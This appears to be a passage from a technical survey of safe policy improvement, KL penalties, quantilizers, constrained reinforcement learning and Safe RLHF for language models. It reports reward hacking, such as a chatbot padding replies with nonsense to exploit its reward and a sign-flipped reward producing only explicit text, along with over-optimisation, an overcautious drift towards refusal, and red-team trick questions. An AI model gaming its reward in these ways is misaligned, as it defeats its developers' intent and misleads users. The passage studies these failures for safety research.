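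That evidence is fairly good. On the grid, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, the researchers repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data and looked at the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large data set might include only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example could make a bad action look good. One SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. That variant has no proof because it can drop a rarely tried action that looks bad, but it did better than the version that has one. The 2015 method was also nearly safe here, though it improved more slowly.

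They also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. Over 300 runs, ordinary learning performed well below the baseline on average. SPIBB beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of runs once the threshold reached 8. Caution was a disadvantage when the baseline was poor. On randomly generated tasks with a nearly random baseline, ordinary learning was safe anyway and improved faster on small data sets.

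As Philip Thomas's group had warned in 2019, a higher overall score can hide more harm. Satija, Thomas and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), removed that loophole by requiring the new policy to match the baseline on every objective at once:

Pr( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every k ) > 1 − δ

The user still chooses weights to set which objectives to improve, but badly chosen weights cannot push any objective much below its baseline level. The baseline also supplies the thresholds, so nobody has to invent them. The work brought together Philip Thomas and Romain Laroche, who had each led one of the two earlier methods. Their algorithm builds on *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which allows small changes to uncertain actions instead of none. On 100 random grid tasks with pits to avoid, the tuned algorithm did worse than the baseline in fewer than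 the permitted 10% of runs, whatever the amount of data. Learning from a weighted sum of the objectives failed far more often.

Satija and colleagues then used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One objective rewarded survival, and another penalised any treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar condition. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, and in 722 of them doctors usually gave no vasopressors. A policy trained only on survival recommended the drugs in 562 of those 722 groups, or 78%. The multi-objective policy that weighted the two objectives equally recommended them in 93, or 13%.

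By the study's own estimates, the survival-only policy had a survival score of about 98, compared with 87 for the multi-objective policy and 65 for the doctors. However, those estimates come from the same kind of records and are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely tried. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for patients. Their results also show that much of the improvement came from well-chosen weights, because a simpler method without the guarantee got the same scores when the weights were equal. The guarantee made a difference when the weights left out rare treatments, because the simpler method then exceeded the doctors' rate of rare treatments on one of the two estimates, while the multi-objective algorithm stayed below it on both.

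By 2021, researchers in this area were reading alignment work. Satija and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Christiano's 2017 paper on human preferences and the 2018 agenda by Leike and others, but they object that methods for learning rewards need fresh feedback from people or a simulator, which stored data can't supply. Work on safe policy improvement continued in its own field. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) changes the policy only at well-documented decisions and otherwise explicitly defers to current practice. If this way of counting past examples were applied literally to a chatbot, the new model would copy the old one almost entirely. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so nearly every count would be zero.

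### Where the KL penalty came from

The KL penalty measures the new model π's distance from a reference model ρ by the *KL divergence*, the average of log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] over the new model's own answers, expressed in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The form that Ouyang and colleagues used for GPT-3 appears in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In it, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. They attribute the idea to two papers by Natasha Jaques and others.

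The older of the two is *Sequence Tutor* (2016), which took a network trained to imitate sequences and improved it with rewards while keeping it close to the original. It credits the technique to *KL control*, a branch of control theory in which a controller earns rewards but is penalized for departing from a prior policy, and cites work by Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen and Konrad Rawlik from 2007 to 2012. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a recent teaching text, also traces the penalty to Jaques.

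Ziegler and colleagues cite no work on safe policy improvement. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), which they also credit, cites neither the 2015 algorithm nor SPIBB. Its closest link to the field is a sentence on estimating a policy's performance from stored data, which cites a 2016 paper by Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill and a 2018 paper co-written by Mohammad Ghavamzadeh. Jaques and colleagues therefore knew of related work by Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, two of the founders of safe policy improvement, but took their penalty from elsewhere.

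Jaques and colleagues faced the same problem as research on safe policy improvement. They had 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and wanted to train a better chatbot without letting it experiment on anyone. Without a KL penalty, the system exploited its reward by asking a question in every turn and filling each reply to the maximum length, often with nonsense. With the penalty, it wrote plausible, cheerful sentences. People rated the version with the penalty at about 14 to 15 points out of 35, and the version without it at about 12. Jaques and colleagues also used the lowest of five noisy estimates of each action's value, which resembles a lower confidence bound but has no stated probability of being correct.

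In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues came close to constrained learning in another way. Runs with the same penalty weight β ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. They therefore set a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β (1 + 0.1e)

This is essentially the multiplier update from the taxi example, except that it multiplies the weight rather than adding to it, and targets an exact distance rather than a maximum. Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller, an engineering term, and cite no research on constrained reinforcement learning, which makes it a rediscovery. They used it to make experiments comparable rather than to make the model safe.

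RLHF did not adopt the rule that a new policy must pass a test before it replaces the old one, although the test would have been easy. An AI company can show paid reviewers a new model's answers before any customer sees them, so it doesn't need importance sampling. In the experiment on vivid description, reviewers preferred the trained model's text to the original's in 86% of 1,024 cases. The 95% lower bound is about 84%, which would easily pass. While training some models, Ziegler and colleagues had reviewers continually compare new outputs with the original model's, but used the results to track progress and then as extra training data.

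On summaries of Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons. If a company had already deployed the model trained with 30,000, a safe improvement rule would have stopped it from switching to the other. Ziegler and colleagues suspect the result came from chance differences between training runs, but that would not be a reason to deploy the worse model.

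A test of this kind is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement. The model trained on 60,000 labels would easily have passed a test against human-written summaries, since reviewers preferred its summaries 96% of the time. They seem to have done so largely because the model copied whole sentences, and copying is quick to check.

The KL penalty has a different weakness, which an accident exposed. A coding error reversed the reward but still kept the model's output close to natural language. Reviewers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The penalty kept the text readable but did not make it harmless, whereas even a small comparison with the original model would have revealed the fault.

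### Quantilizers and rare harms

Alignment theorists had meanwhile proposed their own way of staying near a reference policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, wrote a paper on *quantilizers* that was scheduled for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no objective to avoid causing a crash. A system that picks the highest-scoring action will cause a crash if that makes the most money. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions a trusted base policy might take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them.

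This puts a ceiling on every action. The top slice holds a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and scaling it up to a whole multiplies each probability by 1/q:

π_q(y) ≤ ρ(y) / q

If the base policy does something harmful one time in a million, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% does it at most one time in 10,000, however highly the action scores. A KL limit is much weaker against rare harms. Suppose a model does the harmful thing half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its distance from the reference is:

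½ log(0.5 / 0.000001) + ½ log(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats

Ziegler and colleagues chose targets of 6 and 10 nats for their two style tasks, so this distance is realistic. The gap remains when the two methods move equally far from the base policy. A 1% quantilizer is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy, and a KL limit of 4.6 nats still allows the harm about 38% of the time.

This is because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making an action 500,000 times as likely adds only about 13 nats each time the model takes it. The *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of (π/ρ)² under the reference, minus 1, penalizes such jumps much more. Each limit in the table is the level that a 1% quantilizer just meets.

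| What the limit applies to | Level | Highest rate of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | about 1 in 100 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | about 38 in 100 |

In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a chi-squared penalty for training language models on preferences, and Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one for reinforcement learning more broadly.

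These are worst cases, and a model moves towards a harmful answer only if the reward model overrates it. If the original model gives a harmful answer one time in a million and all other answers score alike, the KL penalty allows that answer to make up half the output once it scores β log(1,000,000), or 13.8β, higher than the rest. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries, which makes the required lead 1.4 points.

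The quantilizer's ceiling also limits good actions. If the base policy gives a brilliant answer one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer can give it at most one time in 10,000. Nor does the ceiling prevent common faults. If the base policy does harm 1% of the time, a 1% quantilizer can do it every time. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the underlying assumption that people may forget to penalise some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. That assumption suits a base policy copied from careful experts better than a raw language model. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-2 model used by Ziegler and colleagues wrote accurate summaries in only 6 of 30 cases.

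Safety tests can therefore catch common faults that a ceiling permits, but a ceiling can cover harms too rare for any practical test to find. Finding no harmful answers in a test of 4,000 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 1,300. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about three million harmless answers. Companies can get a similar ceiling simply by having the reference model write 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability rises at most a hundredfold.

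### When the reward model's errors are extreme

How much the weakness of the KL penalty matters depends on how wrong reward models can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Drake Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this mathematically. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The result depends on the *tails* of the reward model's error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

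If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of an error above t, the reference model gives an answer overrated by more than 10,000 points one time in 100 million. If training raises this to one time in 100 without otherwise changing the model's behaviour, the average score rises by about 100 points or more, but the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.13 nats. If the trained model instead gives answers overrated by more than 100 million points one time in 10,000, the average rises by about 10,000 points and the divergence is only 0.003 nats. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, and the model is no more useful because nearly all of its answers are the same as before.

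By contrast, if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a distance of 0.13 nats can raise the average error by at most about 0.5. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed errors like these, loosening the KL penalty can make the best policy as useful as one likes. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about those models, but the researchers warn that many real-world quantities have heavy tails and that future sources of reward may as well. A 1% quantilizer would limit the damage whether the tails are light or heavy, because it can raise the average size of the overrating at most a hundredfold.

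Other researchers have returned to the question of whether each update helps. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the lack of such a check as a common limitation of reinforcement learning methods for language models. Its add-on uses each new batch of results to judge whether the previous update improved the model, and feeds the answer back into training. This brought gains in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The approach is close to safe policy improvement, but it trains the model to increase measured progress, whereas the 2015 algorithm refuses a new policy until the data support it at a chosen confidence level.

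### A guarantee from human comparisons

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, brought that refusal to RLHF, and this time the Thomas is Philip. They argue that ordinary RLHF returns bad policies too often and offers no guarantee against it. Their algorithm, POSTPI, has the same two stages as its predecessor, policy optimisation followed by a safety test. The user supplies a set of human preferences, an initial policy and a tolerated error δ, and the algorithm ensures that

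Pr( J(π_returned) < J(π_init) ) ≤ δ

where J is the expected return under the true reward, which the algorithm never observes.

Preferences suit this kind of guarantee better than they suit a fixed limit on harm. Comparisons leave every score uncertain by the same constant, which is why they cannot set such a limit alone. When the question is only whether one policy beats another, that constant cancels:

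E[r + 5 | π_new] − E[r + 5 | π_init] = E[r | π_new] − E[r | π_init]

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change which policy is ahead. Nobody has to label outcomes as acceptable, because the initial policy sets the standard. The learned reward is harder to deal with because it is an estimate. A sound test has to allow for chance in how the policies perform and for the possibility that people made too few comparisons to establish what they want.

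Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and report that it reliably met the guarantee. Simulations suit this test because the experimenters know the true reward and can count how often the algorithm returns a worse policy. With a chatbot there is no true reward to measure against, so any check on the guarantee would again depend on human judgement.

The guarantee is also relative to the initial policy. If that policy gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, a replacement that does the same can pass. And since the guarantee covers only a single average, a policy could become more helpful overall but more dangerous on rare occasions. Satija and colleagues had closed this loophole by testing every objective separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) takes a related approach for language models,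 with a separate constraint on harm. POSTPI itself counts as adoption, and a shared author documents the link, but that author had helped start the idea ten years before bringing it into RLHF.

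## What became of constrained reinforcement learning?

Constrained reinforcement learning reached language models in 2023, two years before safe policy improvement did. OpenAI's researchers had built the standard tests for constrained reinforcement learning and suggested combining limits with human feedback, but a group at Peking University did the work of combining them. By 2026 other researchers treated the resulting method as standard, although they still disagreed about whether average harm is the right thing to limit.

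### Constrained Policy Optimization

The 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, tries to keep a policy within its cost limit after every training step, and not only at the end. To do so it has to predict what a new policy would earn and cost before running it. It relies on the *advantage* A(s, a), which is how much more reward the system can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of acting as it usually does. A_C is the same quantity for cost. Starting from the current policy π_k, each step solves:

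maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The averages use the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new one would choose there. The new policy would visit somewhat different states, so the prediction holds only while the two policies stay similar. The last line, the *trust region*, keeps them similar. It sets a firm limit on the same distance that the KL penalty in RLHF uses, but measured from the latest policy instead of a fixed reference.

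Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too long, so CPO replaces the curves with simpler shapes. If Δ is the change in the parameters and c is the current excess over the limit, the problem becomes:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of the reward and the cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows. However many parameters the network has, the algorithm only needs to find one multiplier for each limit and one for the trust region. It recomputes them at each step, whereas the usual method adjusts a multiplier gradually.

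Suppose a taxi has 0.08 collisions a day and must stay at or below 0.1. If each extra kilometre per hour adds about 0.01 collisions, CPO lets the taxi speed up by at most 2 km/h, even if the trust region allows 5. A taxi with 0.13 collisions a day would have to slow down by 3 km/h. If the trust region allowed a change of only 2 km/h, no step would meet both limits, so CPO would ignore fares and slow the taxi by 2 km/h.

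In reality collisions may rise faster than a straight line predicts, so the taxi can still end up over the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution of the trust-region problem can exceed the limit by only so much:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The number ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The bound shows that smaller steps are safer, but it is very loose. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, it allows an excess of 1,400ε. A robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per time step can never exceed a discounted total of 100, so the bound is not useful once ε passes about 0.07. CPO also relies on samples and linear approximations, which the proof does not cover. For extra safety, Achiam and colleagues added a margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter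 an unsafe state.

In the CPO experiments, simulated robots ran in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A multiplier method usually met the limit eventually but violated it at times along the way. In one task, a four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th step, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

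### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder problems in Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots: a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. Each robot can be given one of three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box) at two levels of danger, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no dangers and are for debugging. The dangers include forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every run, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. The software reports reward and cost separately, and the limit in these tests was an average of 25 unsafe time steps per 1,000-step run.

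The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the costs. TRPO is an older algorithm that uses a trust region.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
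| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier methods removed about 97% of the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 41%. This contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blamed the approximations in CPO, which seem to matter more in harder environments.

CPO earned two to three times as much reward as the multiplier methods, but it lost because Ray and colleagues rank any system that breaks its limit below every system that keeps it. The multiplier methods often kept the limit by achieving very little. With Doggo, they earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward. The comparison was also slightly unfair to CPO because it left out the forecast of unsafe states, which had made up for nearly all of CPO's errors in 2017. The study used only three runs per environment, with settings tuned by hand. Even so, the gap in excess cost is too large to attribute to chance, and it gave researchers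 a good reason to prefer the multiplier methods, which take a few lines of code.

### A steadier multiplier

The multiplier's main fault was the oscillation that the taxi showed when its fine rose and fell in a nine-day cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the fault to what engineers call *integral control*. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late and stays high after the cost has come down. Their remedy was the PID controller, which is common in industrial machinery:

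λ = max( 0, K_P v + K_I I + K_D r )

Here v is the current violation, I is the running total of violations, and r is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost in three successive rounds is 45, 35 and 25. With K_I at 0.01, the ordinary multiplier is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so it rises and then holds steady while the cost falls. Adding a proportional term with K_P at 0.02 gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, a penalty that starts strong and eases as the cost approaches the limit. In real training, the cost would then also fall sooner, so less excess would build up in the running total. The third term reacts to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit.

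In four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced violations during training for nearly every multiplier step size that Stooke and colleagues tried. A very large step size also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), presents CPO, Safety Gym and the PID method as one story, in which the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and pointed to a simpler approach. Achiam ends by arguing that most AI safety researchers don't know the established procedures that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers follow to list hazards and check that a design controls them. Even the best constrained algorithm, Achiam writes, will not make a question-answering system give correct medical advice if nobody has assembled correct medical data and ways to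 measure the answers.

After Safety Gym, OpenAI's safety researchers trained systems on human judgements, but without separate costs. Dario Amodei co-wrote a 2020 paper, led by Nisan Stiennon, on summarising text with human feedback, and Alex Ray co-wrote the 2022 paper by Ouyang and others on following instructions. Both papers used a single reward and a KL penalty. OpenAI now labels the Safety Gym code an archive, and the latest change was from April 2023 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the code in February 2024.

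### Safe RLHF

By then, researchers at Peking University were building the field's tools. They released Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and *OmniSafe*, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They checked the library's algorithms in Safety Gym against the results in the original papers. Six of the ten people behind *OmniSafe* then worked on *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for language models and was first released in 2023.

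Safe RLHF asks reviewers to compare answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, and one answer refuses while the other gives a clear, well-organised plan. In ordinary RLHF, a reviewer has to decide which is better overall. In Safe RLHF, the reviewer marks the plan as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. Reviewers also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm.

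Reviewers seem to find separate questions easier to answer. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. Separating goals from constraints therefore has some value for language models too.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model c. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, it minimises:

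−log σ( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ c(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ c(x, y₂) )

The sign s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which sets a fixed boundary that comparisons alone cannot provide. For example, if the cost of a harmless answer moved from −2 to 3, its term would rise from 0.13 to 3.05.

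Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the comparisons alone. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing. The first cost model, trained on both the comparisons and the labels, scored 74.5% and 95.6%. The extra labelling that a threshold requires therefore improved the rankings too.

Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ, by updating a multiplier:

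ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − τ)

This is the taxi's update applied to the logarithm of λ, so the multiplier never reaches zero. In the later rounds α was 0.04 and τ was −3. With λ at 1, an average cost of −1 would raise it to about 1.08, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.92. The language model learns from the combined score (r − λc)/(1 + λ), with the usual KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the steps from getting too large when λ is high.

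The team started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that often gave harmful answers, and ran the process three times. Each round used new answers from the latest model and new labels for those answers. Before the second and third rounds, the team attacked the model with trick questions and added the successful ones to the training prompts. For example, the first model refused to name an ideal murder weapon but went on to discuss knives and guns. The labelling cost about $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000.

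On the team's own test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human reviewers' ratings, the final model would beat the original in roughly 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the constraint. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the multiplier on both measures, which agrees with the earlier results on robots. But Dai and colleagues trained their ordinary RLHF model only on answers from the first round. The fall to 2.45% therefore also reflects two more rounds of data and the trick questions, which might have helped ordinary RLHF as well.

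Safe RLHF describes itself as the first integration of safe reinforcement learning and RLHF, a combination Ray and colleagues had recommended in 2019. It does not cite them, CPO, or the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, which had used the same division by 1 + λ. The only paper on constrained reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2019 that it cites is by Yinlam Chow and others, which Dai and colleagues credit as the source of their objective. They also cite their group's library, which cites Safety Gym. The idea therefore counts as adopted, though looking only for a citation of CPO would miss the connection.

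In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a different purpose, to prevent *over-optimisation*, in which a model keeps raising its reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting better. When training combines several reward models, each has a level beyond which a higher score no longer indicates a better answer. They used those levels as the constraint thresholds, each with its own multiplier, so the limits applied to scores for good qualities instead of harm. They tested this by training a small GPT-2 model to hold conversations. Finding the right levels requires a trusted measure of quality to check the scores against, and if such a measure were easy to obtain, training could use it directly.

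### What the duality theorem covers

Multiplier methods have a theorem behind them. In 2019 Santiago Paternain, Luiz Chamon, Miguel Calvo-Fullana and Alejandro Ribeiro proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, as long as some policy stays strictly within the limits. The multiplier problem then has the same value as the original one:

max over policies within the limits of J(π) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over all π of [ J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

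This is surprising, because reinforcement learning has many of the dents that make fixed penalties fail. But policies can be mixed, and mixing fills in every dent. The taxi earns more by mixing fast and slow driving than by using its third speed, with the same number of collisions, so the third speed, which no fine could select, was never the best option.

Under the theorem, the two values are equal, but training at the best multiplier may still give a policy that breaks the limit. The taxi's best fine is about $89, and at that fine it earns the same amount after fines whether it drives fast or slowly every day. A taxi that maximises those earnings could therefore drive fast every day and have five times the permitted number of collisions.

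The theorem also assumes that every possible policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. And it assumes the true costs, so it does not cover errors in a cost model's scores.

The KL penalty in language-model training removes the taxi's problem. For each λ, exactly one policy is best:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( [ r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ] / β )

Suppose the reference model gives a blunt answer half the time and a cautious answer the other half. The blunt answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and β is 1. Without a limit on cost, the best policy gives the blunt answer 73% of the time. To bring the average cost down to 0.2, it must give the blunt answer 20% of the time, and the formula gives λ ≈ 2.39. Finding λ doesn't require training a model, because it depends only on the reference model's answers and their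 scores.

Xinmeng Huang and colleagues turned this into a method in 2024. They estimate the multiplier from the reference model's answers and then train once with that fixed weight, which avoids the oscillation and much of the computation. The estimate's accuracy depends on the sample, though, and if the best policy relies on answers that the reference model rarely gives, the sample may contain none of them.

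Botong Zhang and colleagues used an intermediate method in 2025, training the model nearly to completion at each multiplier before changing the multiplier. They also bounded how far a real network can fall short of the ideal policy. Ribeiro, one of the colleagues, links this work on language models to earlier research, having also worked on the 2019 theorem and, with Chamon in 2020, on learning under constraints.

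Methods like Safe RLHF, which update the model and the multiplier together, have a further weakness. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that their final model is close to the solution. Theory often promises only that the average over all of training is good, but a company releases one model, and averaging hundreds of language models is impractical. The paper's remedy is an *optimistic* update. In its usual form, such an update moves the multiplier by the latest violation v plus the change since the previous one:

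λ ← λ + η [ v_k + (v_k − v_{k−1}) ]

Over many steps, the changes in violation largely cancel and leave only the latest violation, so λ becomes a running total of violations plus a term proportional to the current one. This is the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added for robots in 2020, apart from the rule that λ cannot fall below zero.

### A limit on the average

The main technical objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost of answers, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. Suppose 95 answers in 100 have a cost of −4 and the other five are seriously harmful, with a cost of 15. The average is −3.05, which satisfies the limit of −3. If costs can go as low as −10, the same limit would allow nearly 70% of answers to be slightly harmful.

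Dai and colleagues knew this. They first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less, but replaced that with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. They lowered the threshold from 0 to −3, which left a margin, and the worst case did not happen on their test, where 2.45% of answers were harmful. But a limit is supposed to hold without luck, and at the same rate on similar questions, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would give 24,500 harmful answers daily.

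An earlier paper by Chow and others already contained a remedy. As Ray and colleagues explained in 2019, it considers limits on the probability of a large cost and on the average cost of the worst outcomes. In the example, the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of 15, so a limit on that average would expose the problem. Safe RLHF credits its objective to the Chow paper but leaves out these limits on rare, severe outcomes.

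Xiyue Peng and colleagues responded in 2024 with *rectified policy optimisation*, which applies the limit to each prompt separately. It counts violations but gives no credit for being safer than necessary, so a harmless answer to one question cannot offset a harmful answer to another. If each answer in the example belongs to a different prompt, the rectified average is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, and training continues to reduce it.

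Rectifying the cost may make the model too cautious. A rectified cost is never negative, so under the ordinary update with a limit of zero, the multiplier could rise but never fall. A single prompt whose cost stays above zero could then keep increasing the penalty for all the others, and the easiest way to lower every cost is to refuse.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a 2026 method by Chittepu and others, as constraining the whole distribution of costs. RAD requires this distribution to *dominate* a comparison distribution. In the simplest version, this means that the share of answers exceeding any given level of harm can be no larger than in the comparison distribution, so many very safe answers cannot offset a few additional terrible ones. Because the standard is relative, it protects people only as well as the comparison distribution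 does.

None of these changes helps if the cost model is wrong. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of answers correctly. Even a strict limit on every answer would let through harmful answers that the model scored as safe, and its training data contains the fewest examples of rare kinds of harm.

### Constrained RLHF in 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) questions whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as much as Dai and colleagues supposed. In its experiment, a model trained only to be helpful beat its starting point on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. The paper concludes that the two qualities tend to go together in language, unlike speed and safety in robotics, where a faster robot has more collisions. Both claims can be true, since a good answer to an ordinary question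 is usually harmless, and the conflict arises with questions like the one about serial killers. The same experiment still supports using a separate cost. Safe RLHF scored 76.5% on harmlessness and also beat the helpful-only model on helpfulness, 79.4% to 72.5%. The paper's own method, which infers the constraint from preferences, reached 82.1% and 80.7%.

Learned costs have not transferred easily between robots and language models. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, presented in 2024, Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri taught simulated robots a cost from labels on stretches of behaviour. Their method marks every moment in an unsafe stretch as 1 and every moment in a safe stretch as 0. Harmless moments appear in both kinds of stretch, but dangerous ones appear only in unsafe stretches, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart. This is close to what Ray and colleagues had proposed,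 except that a program supplied the labels instead of people. When the 2026 experiment applied the method to a language model, the model scored only 54.2% on harmlessness, lower than the model with no cost.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue that Safe RLHF suits chatbots, which are judged on a single reply, better than robots, where small errors in the learned reward and cost build up over a long sequence of actions. Their method learns no reward or cost model. It trains the policy directly on preferences and safety labels, with a multiplier on the share of behaviour that it correctly classifies as safe or unsafe. It produced safe policies more consistently than an adapted Safe RLHF on robot and driving tasks, including some from Safety Gym. With real human feedback on driving, it also completed more of the task.

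Other researchers have tried to avoid retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. An operator could presumably tighten the limit on cost without a new training run, but each answer would take extra computation.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the objective of Dai and colleagues the standard one for constrained RLHF. Its experiment trains Pythia-70m, which has a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's parameters, using the reward and cost models that the Peking group released. It also uses those models to evaluate the training, so the results will not show any kind of harm that the cost model overlooks.

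## What became of fair classification?

Researchers on fair classification wrote some of the most precise constraints in constrained learning, partly because anti-discrimination law had already specified which groups to compare. Language model researchers have hardly used those constraints, but they did adopt a related idea, training a system for whichever group it serves worst, and a strict form of calibration. When they applied either idea to chatbots, the groups were seldom the ones that the law protects.

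### Two definitions of a fair decision

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 for a borrower who would repay) and Ŷ the decision (1 for approval). In symbols, demographic parity is:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1) for every group a

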